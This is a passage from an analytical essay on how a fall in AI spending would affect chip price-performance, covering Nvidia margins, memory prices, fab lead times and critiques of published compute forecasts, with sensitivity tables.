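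Buyers who already have buildings and power gain more, because they pay only for chips. Halving the price of chips is worth two years of progress, and the only case in the table with a longer delay is the plateau with a λ of 1.

The last column is more likely after a short slump, when Nvidia could raise its margin again. Prices could also overshoot. If memory rose to 50% above its starting price after the slump, buyers would fall another seven or eight months behind trend. With a λ of 0.4, they would then be more than a year behind for a while, mostly because of memory prices.

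Published averages could also improve during a slump without any chip getting better or cheaper. By Epoch's figures for the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e had about 2.5 times the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch counts Google's chips at cost. If customers had bought half as many Nvidia chips that quarter and the same number of other chips, average performance per dollar would have been about 6% higher.

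### When each effect would arrive

Suppose that AI spending falls at the start of 2027.

| Time after the fall | What changes | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| One to four quarters | GPU rents, memory prices and used-chip prices, then Nvidia's margin | 2027 |
| Two to three years | The number of chips that factories can make, and new chip designs | 2029–2030 |
| Five years or more | New nodes, and later the accelerators that use them | From 2032 |

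Even the first effects could take a few quarters longer than the table suggests. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so sites started in 2026 will need chips in 2028 unless their owners abandon them.

Volume would fall only after a delay because fabs take time to build. *GATE* cites a study of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. TSMC would probably finish most fabs already under construction, so supply could keep rising through 2028 while orders fell, which would push prices down further.

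Research from the boom would also keep reaching the market during the slump. In a comment under *Slowdown After 2028*, one reader expected unusually fast gains in price-performance until 2030, because recent research on accelerators would produce results and Nvidia's margin would mostly disappear. He thought the lower margin would cut the cost of data centers with Nvidia chips by 30% to 60%. The lower end is plausible, since removing the whole margin would save about 33%, but 60% is too high unless chips make up a far larger share of the cost. His timing still makes sense, so good price-performance figures in 2028 would not be evidence that research had continued through a slump.

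### What published forecasts assume

Most forecasts of computing power ignore any effect of spending on price-performance. In Nesov's, a plateau stops spending growth but doesn't slow progress in price-performance. By the plateau estimates above, his forecast for the next ten years is too high by a factor of about 1.5 if λ is 0.4 and 2.2 if λ is 1.

The commenter who replied with a chip-supply forecast had assumed faster growth for the next three years, 1.35 times a year for hardware and 1.65 times for chip production. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, uses the same two numbers to predict that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25 times a year.

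His long-run forecast depends on spending more than it seems to. He expected production to grow 1.3x a year. If spending stays constant, that requires each unit of chip area to get 23% cheaper every year. Recent trends fit better with chip area per dollar growing about 1.2x a year, in which case spending would have to grow about 8% a year to meet his production forecast. With constant spending, production would grow only 1.2x a year. Using his figure of 1.2x for hardware, total computing power would then grow about 1.4x a year, the same as in Nesov's forecast.

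Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, is also based on supply. It predicts that growth in the world's AI computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, will slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. If supply is the limit, AI companies already want more chips than factories can produce. They could then cut their spending plans somewhat without reducing the number of chips made, so a mild slump would mostly lower prices.

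*GATE* is the exception, because research spending drives hardware progress in the model. With its default values, ten years of constant research spending would make price-performance about 9.5 times better, compared with 16 times if the initial growth rate continued. More than a third of that shortfall comes from the model's ceiling on hardware efficiency rather than the plateau.

The model also has its own version of the price effect. Expanding the stock of computing power quickly costs more per unit, by this factor:

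cost factor = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

Here x is the computing power added in a year as a share of the existing stock, and the defaults are 2 for a and 4 for χ. Adding 50% in a year makes each unit cost 3.75 times as much as it would with very slow expansion, compared with 2.03 times for adding 25%. A slump that slowed expansion from 50% to 25% a year would therefore cut the price by 46%, equivalent to almost two years of progress.

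These defaults probably exaggerate the effect. At the recent pace, with the stock growing 2.6 times in a year and 30% of it wearing out, the formula gives a cost factor of about 15, but Nvidia's chips sell for only about four times what they cost to make.

*GATE* is also poorly suited to predicting whether a slump will happen. In its basic version, a planner who knows the future chooses all investment, so nobody overbuilds by mistake. The model finds that investing $25 trillion in AI today would be optimal. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls this result dubious and notes that real investors are deeply uncertain about their returns. *GATE* is more useful for estimating what a given cut in research would do.

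Other forecasts let users change spending and price-performance separately. Epoch AI does this in its *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which estimates when AI might match human performance, and in its forecast of how many large AI models companies will train. Anyone who lowers spending in such a forecast should probably lower price-performance growth a little too.

Some models fix the growth of computing power in advance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), on verifying agreements to restrain AI development, assumes that computing power doubles every six months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), on how fast to develop AI when safety research might fail, uses the same rate in its main scenario. That simplification is reasonable for their purposes, but a long restraint on AI could reduce chip sales, and neither calculation would include that effect.

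Even forecasts about slower spending usually assume that hardware keeps improving at its past rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), for example, assumes that computation per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. It uses OpenAI's spending projections to estimate when AI agents could do software tasks that take a person a month. With slower growth in computing power, agents would succeed at half of such tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

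In this model, the length of the tasks that agents can do grows in proportion to the growth of computing power. If spending were flat, all growth in computing power would come from price-performance, so a 20% slowdown in price-performance growth would slow AI progress by 20%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply cut investment if AI doesn't earn enough, which would slow the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Slower hardware progress would slow that growth further, but by much less than the spending cut.

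### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the plateau with a λ of 0.4 and earlier research growth of 6.7%, where price-performance improves about 20-fold in ten years. Each row changes one input.

| Input | Values | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying growth in price-performance | 1.3 to 1.49 times a year | 10 to 34 times |
| Research elasticity (λ) | 1 to 0.14 | 13 to 25 times |
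| Research growth before the plateau | 15% to 6.7% a year | 14 to 20 times |
| Postponement of one node | Three years to none | 16 to 20 times |
| Lasting fall in data center prices | None to 22% | 20 to 25 times |

The total improvement depends most on the underlying growth rate, which has little to do with AI spending. If gains from lower precision and similar techniques ran out and growth fell to 1.2 times a year, price-performance would improve only about sixfold in ten years, even without a slump. That is less than the improvement under any of the plateaus in the earlier table.

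However, the underlying rate changes the forecasts with and without a slump by similar proportions, so it hardly affects how long a plateau delays progress. That delay ranges from five months to almost four years, depending on λ and earlier research growth. For the first few years after a fall in spending, Nvidia's margin and memory prices affect price-performance more than either of these.

The value of a price cut can also depend on which kind of performance the buyer needs. Halving the price of a GPU is worth two years of progress to a buyer who needs arithmetic and, at the growth rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, about nine years to one who needs memory bandwidth. Companies that mainly run existing models often need bandwidth, so they would gain the most from a slump, and slower research would take the longest to erase their gain.
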